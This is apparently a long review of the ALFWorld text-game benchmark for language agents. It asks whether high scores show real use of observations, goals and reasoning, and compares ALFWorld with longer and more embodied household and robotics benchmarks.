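Ye and colleagues also put models in ALFWorld rooms with no goal and up to 100 steps to explore. Qwen2.5-7B discovered 19.3% of what there was to find, and only 11.2% after ordinary GRPO training. In one room, an agent trained on tasks alone stopped after one step without visiting anything. Two models from 2025 discovered more, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 52.3% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 96.8%. Poor exploration is therefore a problem with the small models, and training them to complete tasks can make it worse.

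Larger models can still ignore what they find. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in three benchmarks of coding, terminal and office-style tasks. In AppWorld, where agents manage things like emails and calendars, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b saw, in 97.54% of runs, a description of a command that returns the solution, but it used the command in 0.53%. In Terminal-Bench, the three models tested found the solution in about 80% of runs and used it in 37% to 50%.

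Models may sometimes leave a planted solution unused because they might regard it as cheating. But that can't easily explain why the prompt that worked best with planted solutions also gave the best results on the original Terminal-Bench, which had none. More reasoning also helped. On the version of Terminal-Bench with planted solutions, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 37% at its highest.

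Reinforcement learning can also detach a model's reasoning from its input. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this "template collapse". They start from an identity in information theory:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z) is the overall variety of the model's reasoning Z. I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning depends on the input X, and H(Z | X) measures how much it varies when the input stays the same. Researchers usually monitor H(Z | X), which can stay high while the model writes the same boilerplate in many different ways.

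Wang and colleagues detect the problem by working out which of 64 prompts most probably produced a piece of reasoning. If the reasoning does not depend on its input, this method picks the right prompt only about once in 64 tries. In their experiments on planning, mathematics, web navigation and code, dependence on the input was associated with better final performance, while variety alone was associated with slightly worse performance.

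They don't report results on ALFWorld, and the responsiveness scores above suggest that the GiGPO agents have not collapsed in this way. But an agent that had collapsed might still do well in the game, because Patrol can win using very little of its input.

### What the tests leave open

Chen and Chen ran each agent once per game and always used its most probable command. Four of their six models had trained on the game, but only one of those four was a 7B model, and none of the six was a frontier model. They point out that agents trained without the list, or trained only to imitate demonstrations, might read their input differently. They did not test most of the best systems of 2026, so nobody knows how much of a 97% or 98% score would remain under these tests. The whole set takes only 15 to 40 minutes per agent on one graphics processor.

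Another difficulty is that the agents had never encountered an empty observation, a decoy or a command that fails at random, so a lower score may reflect unfamiliar conditions and not an inability to observe. This weakens the evidence from games that an agent lost under the new conditions, but not from those it won. The 7B GiGPO agent won 100 games without observations, so it didn't need them to win those games.

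Using the list may also be reasonable. Chen and Chen acknowledge that people could use their tests to dismiss agents whose reliance on a list does no harm in practice. Each page of a shopping website has a fixed set of buttons, and an agent can safely choose among them. A kitchen has no such list, and neither did the simulator in which the agents that Shridhar and colleagues trained with a list solved no tasks.

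Chen and Chen propose training a control agent on the disturbed games. If it did well on them, the original agents' losses would reflect a lack of practice, but if it still failed, the losses would have a more basic cause.

Ye and colleagues ran a similar test. They made three altered versions of the 274 test games, one with objects in new places, one with new conditions for using things, such as a container that starts closed, and one with extra objects similar to the target. The first version should also lower the score of a script like Patrol, whose search order depends on objects being in their usual places. The agent trained only on tasks did much worse on the altered games. The agent that had also trained to explore had a smaller drop in score, and the drop was smallest when it could look around the room before receiving its goal. They did not blank out the observations or tamper with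 the list, so their experiment doesn't show which of the two the better agent was reading.

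## Does a high score show that the agent acts on its task?

An agent can't score 90% on ALFWorld without using the goal, because only the goal identifies which of the many objects in a room matters and where it has to go. When the goal included a hint naming a receptacle, Chen and Chen's best agent went there first, even if the hint was false. But the goal stays the same for the whole game, so a normal game shows little about whether the agent keeps using it. For example, an agent that has just washed a mug and walked to a cabinet can often guess its next command without the goal. Several recent studies test this by removing, swapping or rewording the goal.

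### Playing on without a goal

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* replaced the goal with "xxxx" in 150 situations from the middle of ALFWorld games. The researchers kept the history, the current observation and the list of commands, but removed the agent's earlier reasoning, which might have disclosed the goal. Each of five models replied ten times to each situation. The instructions allowed them to reply with either a command or a question for the user.

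The researchers also sorted the situations by whether the context suggested a next move. If an agent has picked up a cellphone and arrived at a closed safe, the obvious next command is to open the safe, but if it has picked up the cellphone and not yet gone anywhere, it still has to choose a destination. There were 104 situations of the first kind, 35 of the second, and 11 that fitted neither.

| Model | Asked about the goal | Sent a command | Sent a command, next move suggested | Sent a command, choice still open |
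|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 18.7% | 81.3% | 99.7% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 22.5% | 72.8% | 93.7% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 10.7% | 88.0% | 98.3% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.1% | 91.5% | 96.3% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1% | 98.5% | 99.5% | 95.4% |

When given no goal, all five models usually carried on anyway. The stronger models' behavior depended more on whether the context suggested a move. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol almost never asked for a goal when the context suggested one, but usually asked when it didn't. Qwen3-8B hardly ever asked in either case.

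Most of the models noticed that the goal was missing. According to GPT-5.4's labels, four of the five acknowledged this in 85% to 96% of the replies in which they still sent a command. GPT-5.6-Sol did so in only 3%, but it returned very little reasoning, typically about 100 characters, so the low rate is weak evidence that it failed to notice.

### Is it just a sensible guess?

ALFWorld has only six task types, and all of them involve finding an object and taking it somewhere or using it there. If an agent is holding a cellphone in front of a closed safe, opening the safe is probably a good action under most goals that would have brought it there, and asking a question might seem less helpful.

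Wrong guesses also do little harm in this game. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, replayed the wrong commands that 14 fast decision models chose in ALFWorld. Between 86% and 90% of those commands added at most one command to the shortest solution, and almost none made the game unwinnable.

The "xxxx" test can't distinguish a sensible guess from neglect of the goal, because without a goal no command is wrong. The labels help a little with this distinction. When Qwen3-8B's output noted that the goal was missing but still gave a command, 48% of those commands depended on details that only the goal could supply. The rest would have served any plausible goal or only gathered information. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 90% depended on such details, so many of its commands were guesses about what the goal was.

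A second experiment in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* measured how guessing affects success over a whole game. The researchers gave the agents only the keyword goals mentioned earlier, such as "kettle shelf", and scored them against the original goal. A model that asked about a missing requirement received the full goal. GPT-5.6-Sol never asked in 150 games, and its success rate fell only from 94.7% to 90.0%. When the researchers blocked questions, it scored 94.0%, so the drop is probably noise. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate did not fall. Qwen3-8B's fell from 72.0% to 53.3%, although it asked more often.

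Guessing the usual goal works very well for a strong model in ALFWorld. It works much worse in ScienceWorld. When the researchers deleted details from the ScienceWorld instructions, such as which box to choose for which result, GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate fell from 84.0% to 52.0%. The model lost 62 games that it had won with the full instructions, and in 59 of them it never asked a question. A high ALFWorld score can't reveal this habit of guessing without asking, because guessing seldom makes a model fail in ALFWorld.

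### Swapping the goal

A better way to separate guessing from neglect is to give the agent a complete goal that conflicts with what the context suggests. The researchers did this in 161 ALFWorld situations, changing only the goal so that the next command in the original recording became wrong. That command might take the wrong object, put the right one in the wrong place, or skip a step such as washing. The researchers replayed each game to check that the new goal was achievable.

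They then fine-tuned seven open models to imitate recorded games and measured how often each one repeated the old command.

| Model | Before training | After 20 updates | After 800 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.4% | 6.6% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 3.5% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.1% | 5.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% | 2.1% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2% | 8.4% | 37.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% | 11.1% | 42.9% |
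| Ministral-8B | 6.0% | 14.0% | 55.0% |

Every model repeated the old command more often as training went on. The scores before training are a poor baseline, because a reply in the wrong format counts as not repeating the command. The rise after update 20 is a better measure, and it ranges from 10 points for Qwen3-14B to 41 for Ministral-8B. The defence based on the six task types doesn't apply to this rise, because the new goal was in the prompt. Reinforcement learning also raised Qwen3-4B's rate, from 1.4% to 12.6%.

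Even so, the Qwen models dropped the old command in at least about four out of five replies, though this doesn't show that they chose a correct one instead. A Qwen3-8B model trained on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and the shopping benchmark WebShop together repeated the old ALFWorld command in only 7% of replies, but it chose the next command of a checked solution in only 13%. Other commands may also have been right, so the share of correct replies is at least 13%.

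#### Why training might cause this

The demonstrations probably explain this. The expert in each recorded game was pursuing the goal, so the history always matches it. A model can often predict the next command from the last few commands alone, and its training loss then falls just as it would if the model had used the goal.

The researchers also tracked attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier word as it writes. Over training, the average weight on goal words fell and the weight on words in the current observation rose. This is weaker evidence than the swaps because a model may use the goal without attending to it directly, through later words that can carry information about it.

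#### Two cellphones in a safe

Qwen3-8B repeated the old command more often as training went on, even when the researchers trained it on demonstrations in which the agent restated its goal before each move.

In one of the test situations, the agent is holding cellphone 1 in front of drawer 1, and the new goal is to put two cellphones in the safe. A correct solution takes seven commands:

1. go to safe 1
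2. open safe 1
3. move cellphone 1 to safe 1
4. go to shelf 1
5. take cellphone 2 from shelf 1
6. go to safe 1
7. move cellphone 2 to safe 1

The trained model correctly restated that the two cellphones belong in the safe, but then typed "move cellphone 1 to drawer 1", which would have won the game under the old goal.

The mistake need not lose the game. If the agent noticed it at once, it could take the phone back out and finish in nine commands instead of seven, well within the usual limits of 30 or 50. The experiment measured only the next command, so it doesn't show how many games these mistakes would lose. Running full games in which the goal changes partway through would show this, especially with agents that score above 90%.

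#### A penalty for ignoring the goal

The researchers propose a remedy called Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood, or TPNLL. During training, it compares how well the model predicts a recorded reply under the real goal and under a similar but different goal. The comparison is a ratio of two losses:

ρ = (loss under the different goal) / (loss under the real goal)

A ratio well above 1 means that the reply makes much more sense to the model under the real goal. TPNLL adds a penalty when the ratio falls below ρ₀, its value for the same example before training:

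penalty = 0.3 × max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ)

Suppose the losses start at 1.2 and 1.0, so their ratio ρ₀ is 1.2. If training lowers them to 0.33 and 0.30, the model predicts the reply much better, but the ratio falls to 1.1 and the penalty is about 0.026. If training lowers them to 0.45 and 0.30, the ratio rises to 1.5 and there is no penalty.

They tested the trained models on cooling and pick-two tasks, which they had left out of training. Qwen3-8B solved 54.9% of these games after ordinary fine-tuning and 59.4% with TPNLL. These are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations of 4.4 and 2.8 points, so the 4.5-point gain could easily be due to chance. The evidence for a gain is stronger for Qwen3-14B, which rose from 57.9% to 65.1% with smaller standard deviations, and for Qwen3-4B under reinforcement learning, which rose from 46.7% to 59.4%. The substitute goals had to resemble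 the real one, since random substitutes gave almost no benefit, perhaps because the recorded reply was already implausible under them.

### Following the words of the goal

Some models have nearly the opposite problem. They follow the goal's words too closely and miss what it requires. Yang and colleagues found this in Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that takes a situation and a list of options and returns a probability for each option, without writing any reasoning. Jev solved 42 of the 134 unseen games (31%).

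To find out which decisions went wrong, they replayed games that the hand-coded expert had won and asked Jev for a command at each step. They focused on steps where the agent has to go somewhere or open something to prepare for a later step, and already has the information to do so. On the seen games, Jev was right at 99% of these steps when a correct command named the goal's object or destination, but at 36% when only wrong commands did. On the unseen games, the figures were 95% and 43%. When only wrong commands named the object or destination on the seen games, 89% of Jev's errors shared a word with the goal, compared with 12% if its errors had been random.

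#### The unwashed knife

Jev's probabilities in the butterknife game described earlier show how this happens. Jev correctly picked up the knife, with a probability of 0.98. It then gave "go to drawer 1" a probability of 0.60 and "go to sinkbasin 1" only 0.17, so it took the unwashed knife to the drawer. When the researchers put Jev back on the expert's path and the knife was clean, it chose the drawer again, which was then correct.

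Yang and colleagues then had a program try every command in a copy of the game and add each result to its option. The entry for the sink now showed that going there would make it possible to clean the knife. Jev's probability for the sink rose to 0.83, and its probability for the drawer fell to 0.07.

This help raised the number of unseen games Jev solved from 42 to 116 (87%). When Jev was shown only what the game would print next, it solved 79. A simple rule that picked the option sharing the most words with the goal solved only 18 games with the same information as Jev's best run, so Jev was making good use of that information. The 87% isn't comparable with ordinary scores, though, because the copy of the game let Jev look into places before going there.

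#### Same goal, different wording

Changing only the wording of the goal changed Jev's choices. At the misleading steps of cleaning, heating and cooling tasks, Yang and colleagues switched between the two goal templates, such as "put a clean butterknife in drawer" and "clean some butterknife and put it in drawer", changing nothing else. Accuracy rose from 6% to 73% on steps that had originally used the first form, and fell from 66% to 11% on those that had used the second. Even with "put some butterknife in drawer after cleaning it", Jev was correct only 24% of the time, so it seems to follow the order in which the goal mentions the actions.

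Part of the problem is that Jev often fails to identify the next subgoal. When asked for it separately, Jev named the right one every time if the goal listed the actions in order, but only 33% of the time if the goal described the end result. Even when it named the right subgoal, it made the right move only 68% of the time. Adding its own answer to the input raised this to 86%.

Li and colleagues found the same gap with a different test. Jev chose correctly in about 72% of 644 ALFWorld situations, but it answered almost every factual question about them correctly, such as what it was holding and which places it had visited. Adding the relevant facts to its input improved its choices by 5 points, and adding the next subgoal improved them by 16.

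Other systems show the same pattern as Jev. Among the six strongest of the 18 systems tested, 68% to 82% of wrong choices in ALFWorld came in situations where the system had answered all the factual questions correctly. The six included OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-6.1, but about a third of the commands counted as its errors of this kind were just as good as the expected command.

A high score rules out a weakness as severe as Jev's. Jev solved only 5% to 19% of the cooling, heating and cleaning games, which make up 75 of the 134 unseen games. An agent that always missed the hidden step in those games could score at most 44%. But an agent could still score above 90% while neglecting its goal in the way the swapped goals reveal, because ordinary games never change the goal.

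### Does the written reasoning guide the agent?

Unlike Jev, most language agents write out their reasoning before each command. Sensible reasoning doesn't prove that the agent is acting on its task, as the cellphone case shows. *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, from a game in which the agent needs a soap bar. The agent takes a soap bottle from cabinet 1 and puts it back. Its next thought is to search cabinet 1 for the soap bar, although it has just seen that the soap bar isn't there. It gets stuck in a loop and loses.

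They traced such failures to the standard ReAct instruction to think about the current situation and plan the next actions. Their alternative, ReflAct, has the model reflect on its state in relation to the goal. In the soap bar game, this change led the agent to go elsewhere, and it won.

| Model | No reasoning | ReAct | ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1% | 85.1% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3% | 53.0% | 66.4% |
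| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.7% | 81.3% | 83.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6% | 29.1% | 60.5% |

ReAct reasoning helped all four models overall, but models also lost some games with it that they won without it. Writing a thought first sharply narrows the range of commands an agent is likely to choose, which helps only if the thought is right. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote a thought first, the average entropy of its choice of command, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, fell from 1.23 to 0.30.

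Kim and colleagues also tested having the agent state only its situation or only its goal. With Llama-3.1-8B, neither did better than ReAct. This fits the finding that Qwen3-8B restated its goal and then ignored it. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the instruction, because ReflAct also changes the worked example in the prompt, and Verma and colleagues showed that older models depended strongly on such examples.

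#### Reasoning in trained agents

Training can improve an agent's commands without making its reasoning more useful. In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on replies that contained reasoning followed by a command. They then tested each model both with its reasoning and when made to start its reply with the command. Performance improved by about the same amount in both cases. The reasoning still helped at the end of training, but no more than it had at the start.

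They also replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another situation that led to a different command. In ALFWorld, models from later in training more often kept the command they would have given without any reasoning. This could be a good sign, since an agent should ignore reasoning that doesn't fit its situation. But it also means that the written reasoning affects the agent's actions less, so it is a less reliable guide to why the agent took them.

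To address this, they trained on the reasoning alone, without the command, in 30% of the examples. This raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on the held-out cooling and pick-two games from 55% to 63%.

Wang and colleagues also suggest why template collapse happens. Many training methods apply general pressures, such as keeping the model close to its starting point or keeping its output varied. When every attempt at a task earns the same reward, only these pressures remain, and they push the reasoning towards boilerplate that would suit any input.

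The proposed fix is to skip the tasks whose rewards vary least. With Qwen2.5-3B and the training method PPO, this raised the best success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake, a game of crossing slippery ice.

If the same mechanism operates in ALFWorld, it could become stronger as agents approach a perfect score. An agent with a 95% chance of winning each game would win all eight practice attempts in about two thirds of games, leaving only the general pressures.

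## Are the tasks long-horizon, and in what sense embodied?

Papers often introduce ALFWorld as a long-horizon, embodied benchmark. Support for the first label usually goes back to the ReAct paper (Yao et al.), which says that a task can have more than 50 locations and take an expert more than 50 steps. *Better Slow than Sorry* (2025) claims that every task has more than 50 locations and takes an expert more than 50 steps. That can't be right, because no agent could then win under the usual limit of 50 steps. The bathroom game described earlier has 17 receptacles, and its player won in nine commands.

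### How many commands a game takes

Several papers report measured task lengths. *PACE* (Li and colleagues) counts the commands in the demonstrations it uses for five of the six task types. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a study of errors in agents' memories, gives the range and average length of its recorded games. *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the average length of games won by a 1.5B agent trained with its method. The table lists these with figures from earlier sections.

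| What the figure covers | Commands per game |
|---|---|
| Shortest solutions to the 274 test games, with every location known | 5.6 on average |
| Games won by *EVOKE*'s main agent | about 8.0 on average |
| Games won by the 1.5B agent in *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* | 8.65 on average |
| Patrol, the script that wins every unseen game | 9.7 on average |
| Demonstrations used by Li and colleagues | median 14, with one in ten longer than about 33 |
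| About 1,000 successful replays of the hand-coded expert's plans | 17 on average |
| Recorded games in *The Trap of Trajectory* | 20.1 on average, from 9 to 49 |

The demonstrations are about twice as long as the games that trained agents win, partly because the agents' averages leave out the games they lost. The demonstrations also contain optional commands, such as the "look around" that opens the example printed in *The Trap of Trajectory*. These commands may be why the paper's shortest game has nine steps when some games need only four.

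Yao and colleagues' more careful wording, "can", is correct for the hand-coded expert. Yang and colleagues gave it up to 60 steps, and it failed to finish 12 of the 134 unseen games. But Patrol wins those 12 games, so they run long because of how the expert searches, not because of the chores. The expert checks receptacles in the order given by a built-in table of where each type of object is usually found.

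A figure of 50 steps fits ALFRED much better than ALFWorld. According to Bang and colleagues, ALFRED has 8,055 demonstrations with 428,000 image-action pairs, or about 53 small actions per demonstration. ALFWorld combines most of these small actions into single commands.

### Long searches and long plans

A game can be long because the agent has to look in many places or because it has to do many things in the right order. An average demonstration has 17 commands, and at most about six of them are steps that have to be done in order. The rest are mostly searching, which takes persistence but not much planning, because the agent can just check the next place on its list.

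Some of the longest games are long only because the agent wastes steps. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) prints six games in which its own agent succeeded and two rival agents ran out of steps. Across the six games, 30 of the winning agent's 38 "go to" commands led to a new place. The agent trained with GiGPO kept moving among the same three to seven places, and about a third of the steps taken by the agent trained with GRPO were commands that had no effect. These games were selected to show the paper's method at its best, but they illustrate how a chore that takes six commands can fill a 50-step episode.

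*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the number of operations a task requires from the number a run takes, which repeated failures can raise from 20 to 80. It calls a task long-horizon only if the outcome materially depends on remembering the state, tracking dependencies or recovering from errors over many interactions. ALFWorld meets this definition weakly, since the best agent in Chen and Chen's tests won 91.8% of unseen games while seeing only its last two steps.

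#### Work and depth

Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, offer a more exact way to measure length. They study tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a computer terminal, and they borrow two quantities from parallel computing. The *work* of a task is the number of operations it needs when the agent knows everything about its environment. The *depth* is the number of turns that must follow one another, because the agent can't choose its next commands until it has read the last output:

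D = min over π of [ max over e of n(π, e) ]

Here π is a strategy, e is an environment the agent might face, and n is the number of turns π needs in e. Depth is therefore the fewest turns that are enough in every such environment. A whole script sent in one turn counts as one turn, even if it has branches for everything the agent might find.

By these measures, ALFWorld's tasks require little work, about 5.6 commands, and have almost no depth. Patrol is a branching script of this kind. An agent that could send programs instead of single commands could read the opening description, send Patrol and win any unseen game in one turn. ALFWorld accepts only one command per turn, so the agent has to spread the same script over about ten turns, but it needn't make any new decisions along the way.

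An agent still needs to read the game's replies. Li and colleagues trained a 7B model to send up to eight commands at once without reading the replies in between, and gave it nine turns per game. It won 48.7% of the unseen games in the five task types they used. A typical mistake was to send "go to cabinet 4", "open cabinet 4" and "take mug from cabinet 4" together, before knowing whether the cabinet had a door or contained a mug. Patrol avoids this by basing each command on what it has just found.

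ALFWorld is not unusual in this. When Huang and colleagues told agents how many turns they had, 94% of the automatically generated terminal tasks that the models solved at all took three turns or fewer. Their own 105 tasks are deeper because each stage contains a step where the usual approach goes wrong in that particular software, and the agent can discover this only by running it. None of the six models they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed half of these tasks.

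#### The hardest dependency in the game

ALFWorld's pick-two tasks have its longest chain of dependent subgoals, and weaker agents find them difficult. Li and colleagues left these tasks out of their study because their model, after learning from demonstrations, completed fewer than 10% of them even with 150 steps, so a shortage of steps can't explain the failures. They also quote results for 7B agents trained on all six task types, which won 64.7% of pick-two games after GRPO, 79.2% after GiGPO and 90.0% after BEACON, a newer method that credits an agent for reaching milestones.

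ALFWorld tests whether a small model can carry out a plan of about eight commands. This is no longer much of a test for a strong model. With a correct hint about the object's location, Chen and Chen's best agent won all but one game.

#### Tests with longer tasks

ScienceWorld, a text benchmark of school science experiments, resembles ALFWorld more than most long tests do. Li and colleagues grouped its tasks by the length of the simulator's own solution, which is 6 to 22 actions in the short group and 35 to 153 in the long group. They excluded some tasks with solutions of up to 333 actions. Length alone doesn't make the tasks harder. Their agent solved 44.9% of the short group and 57.4% of the long group, although the groups contain different experiments and the agent had more turns for the long tasks.

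The more important difference is that a mistake in ScienceWorld can be final. In one game, an agent had to find out whether an apricot conducts electricity and put it in a yellow or a purple box. It wrote the commands to build a circuit and the command to put the apricot in the yellow box in the same batch. All the wiring commands failed, but the apricot still went into the yellow box, and the episode ended at once with a score of −100.

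A person could finish an ALFWorld task such as putting a clean cloth in a bathtub in a few minutes. Other agent tests are much longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending business and uses more than 20 million tokens of text, although each decision is simple. It also cites RE-Bench, which gives agents up to eight hours for a machine-learning research task. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) has 46 terminal tasks in fields such as chip design, climate science and the reproduction of experiments.

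### A household with very little physics

An embodied agent senses and acts through a body in an environment. *LifeMem* classifies ALFWorld and ScienceWorld as "embodied action", although its agents read and write only text. ALFWorld's text game represents the agent's body only by which receptacle the agent is at and what it is holding.

Actions in the text world are simple. Crossing the room and heating an egg each take one command, and any object fits into any receptacle. Nothing slips, spills or breaks, and nothing moves unless the agent moves it. BUTLER's success rate in new rooms fell from 35% in the text world to 10% in the 3D simulator, which itself leaves out much of what makes a real kitchen difficult.

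Most mistakes in the text game only use up steps. An agent that puts the wrong cup in the cabinet can take it out again. In the replays described earlier, even a wrong command from a weak decision model usually added no more than one command to the shortest solution. An agent with enough steps left therefore has little reason to think before acting.

The visual form of ALFWorld is more fully embodied than the text form because the agent has to recognise objects in a picture, but in most published tests it still does not steer or aim.

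Recent tests of robot control show some of what these simplifications leave out. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) includes tasks such as folding a blanket and opening a jam jar. On its 456 core tests, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon solved between 22% and 34%, depending on the model and on the program that connected it to the task. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 closed the lid of a glass jar and carried the jar to its goal, while GPT-6 Astra knocked the jar over. A text agent that types "take jar 1 from shelf 1" can't knock the jar over.

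### What ALFWorld leaves out of ALFRED

Shridhar and colleagues call their six task types a subset "to start with". They left out ALFRED's step-by-step instructions and the tasks that involve slicing an object or using a portable container.

Slicing would have lengthened the plans, because an agent that carries one object at a time has to fetch a knife, cut the apple and put the knife down before it can pick up a slice. It would also have added an action that the agent couldn't undo.

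Portable containers make the order of the steps matter. Stanford AIMS Lab's *EmbodiedBench* page shows older vision-language models failing at the goal "Put a pan with an apple in it in the fridge". Gemini 1.5 Pro planned to pick up the pan and then the apple, which is impossible with the pan already in hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the right order, putting the apple in the pan before lifting the pan, but still failed. *AgentSpec* (2026), a study of the components that people build around embodied agents, includes one such task among its seven from ALFRED, in which the agent must put a box with keys in it on a chair. It allows 200 steps per task.

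ALFWorld drops ALFRED's step-by-step instructions, which makes planning harder but also removes most of the language. An ALFRED agent has to connect each instruction with what it sees, while an ALFWorld agent normally gets only a goal written from one of a dozen templates.

### Abilities that a score can't register

#### Asking about an unclear goal

In the ordinary game, the agent has no one to ask, and the goals are never ambiguous, since any cloth will do if the goal says "cloth". *Better Slow than Sorry* changes the rules on the 134 unseen games so that the agent can ask questions, such as where to look for a knife. This tests whether the agent knows when it needs help with the search. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* includes a variant that cuts goals down to keywords, which comes closer to testing whether an agent notices that it doesn't know what the user wants.

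#### Avoiding harm

An ALFWorld agent can't leave a tap running or start a fire, and it wouldn't be penalized if it could. *VESTABENCH* (Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader, 2025) is a household benchmark that would penalize it. Its 150 tasks include 100 in the VirtualHome simulator and 50 adapted from BEHAVIOR-100, a set of everyday household activities. Each task has goals for success and separate conditions for safety.

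In one example, the agent has to make toast and put it on a plate. The success goal is that the bread is on the plate, and the safety condition is that the toaster is off. The bread is already in the toaster at the start, which is meant to confuse an agent that expects to find it elsewhere. The reference plan has ten steps, and an agent could skip switching off the toaster and still deliver the toast. Another 30 tasks have harmful instructions that the agent should not carry out.

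Sadhu and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-Mini with ReAct prompting and a stronger model that criticised its first attempt. It succeeded on 54% of the VirtualHome tasks and met the safety conditions on 38%. On the BEHAVIOR tasks, it succeeded on 78% and met the safety conditions on 74%. Its plans averaged 16 steps on VirtualHome and 22 on BEHAVIOR, about as long as ALFWorld's expert demonstrations, so length is unlikely to explain the low scores. The models date from 2025, and stronger ones would probably do better. Removing the safety guidelines from the prompt lowered the safety scores in most of the tests, so the agents' care came partly from the instructions.

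#### Coping with change

A room in ALFWorld stays as the agent left it. Two variants described earlier relax this a little. Chen and Chen made valid commands fail at random, and Ye and colleagues moved objects before the game began. Neither variant has a person or pet that moves things during a game, which a household robot would have to expect.

In physical tests, things can change without the designers planning it. In CALVIN, a robot arm has to meet five goals in a row, and an object can slip. One model lost a block while carrying it and had to pick it up again, so it started stacking in round 28, while a model that kept its grip started in round 13.

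#### Remembering across tasks

By default, an agent starts each ALFWorld game with no memory of earlier ones. Having found the mugs in cabinet 4 helps it later only if the experimenter passes that memory on and the next game happens to use the same room. *LifeMem* tests whether experience from earlier games helps in later ones, under a strict limit of 20 steps that leaves little room for wasted searching. WorldLines, a 2026 benchmark with 331 test cases, tests embodied agents on memory that spans several sessions.

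### Household tests with images

EmbodiedBench is a 2025 benchmark for vision-language models, and its household part, EB-ALFRED, takes its tasks from the same source as ALFWorld. *Recover, Don't Just Continue* (2026), which uses EB-ALFRED to test a model that learns from physical failures, lists six groups of tasks. Base tasks have plain goals, Common tasks need common sense, Complex tasks have complicated instructions, Visual tasks describe objects by their looks, Spatial tasks describe them by their position, and Long tasks are longer. As in ALFWorld, the simulator determines whether the agent has succeeded.

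*RoboAgent* reprints scores for three models from 2024 and early 2025:

| Model | Base | Common | Complex | Visual | Spatial | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 54% | 68% | 46% | 52% | 54% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70% | 64% | 72% | 58% | 52% | 58% | 62.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68% | 68% | 70% | 68% | 62% | 70% | 67.7% |

For all of these models, tasks that described objects by position or appearance were at least as hard as the long tasks. Since then, however, the long tasks have remained harder to improve on. *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (2026) gave newer models extra tools, and the best average on EB-ALFRED reached 92%, but the tools added only one point on the long tasks.

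EB-ALFRED also uses abstract commands. One of them, "find a Pan", does some of the searching that takes up most of an ALFWorld game. EB-ALFRED therefore requires less searching than ALFWorld, but it demands more visual perception and a better understanding of the instruction.

*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most current household scores. Its benchmark, the Embodied Agent Arena, draws on 32 existing benchmarks and adds new tests. Of its 1,000 cases, 157 test planning, with tasks from ALFRED, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, VirtualHome and others. Ten models each attempted every planning task once.

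| Model | All 157 planning tasks | 40 ALFRED and ALFWorld tasks | 182 robot manipulation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Astra | 80.3% | 29 won | 41.8% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 70.1% | 30 won | 44.0% |
| Three open-weight models | 19.1% to 31.2% | 4 to 8 won | 9.9% to 20.9% |

Completing 29 or 30 of 40 tasks is far below the near-perfect scores in the text game. The margin of error with so few tasks is about 14 percentage points, and the published total combines ALFRED and ALFWorld. Still, at least eight of the ten models failed on each of 24 tasks, so these household chores remain hard when the agent has to see.

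One failure shows how much the text game's object names help. The goal was to clean a bar of soap and put it in the basin of a bathtub. The simulator treats Bathtub and BathtubBasin as separate objects, and a DeepSeek model put the clean soap in Bathtub, meeting only one of three conditions. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake but noticed it and moved the soap. In the text version of the bathroom game described earlier, the only tub listed is "bathtubbasin 1".

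#### How well people do

People find these chores easy, even with a clumsy interface. For the 2020 ALFRED paper, five people completed 91% of 100 tasks in unseen rooms of the simulator, using a keyboard and mouse to make the same small movements available to the models. That rate is a useful reference point for agents that steer a body and aim at objects. It is of little use for judging agents in the text game, where movement and aiming are automatic and a script wins every unseen game.

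### The case for a simple game

ALFWorld's deliberate simplifications are why so many teams can use it. The text games run on an ordinary processor, and Shridhar and colleagues found that training in text was about seven times faster than in the simulator. By contrast, a single body-control task in the Embodied Agent Arena could use up to two million tokens. Thirteen such tasks accounted for 81.7% of the tokens Astra used on planning tasks it failed.

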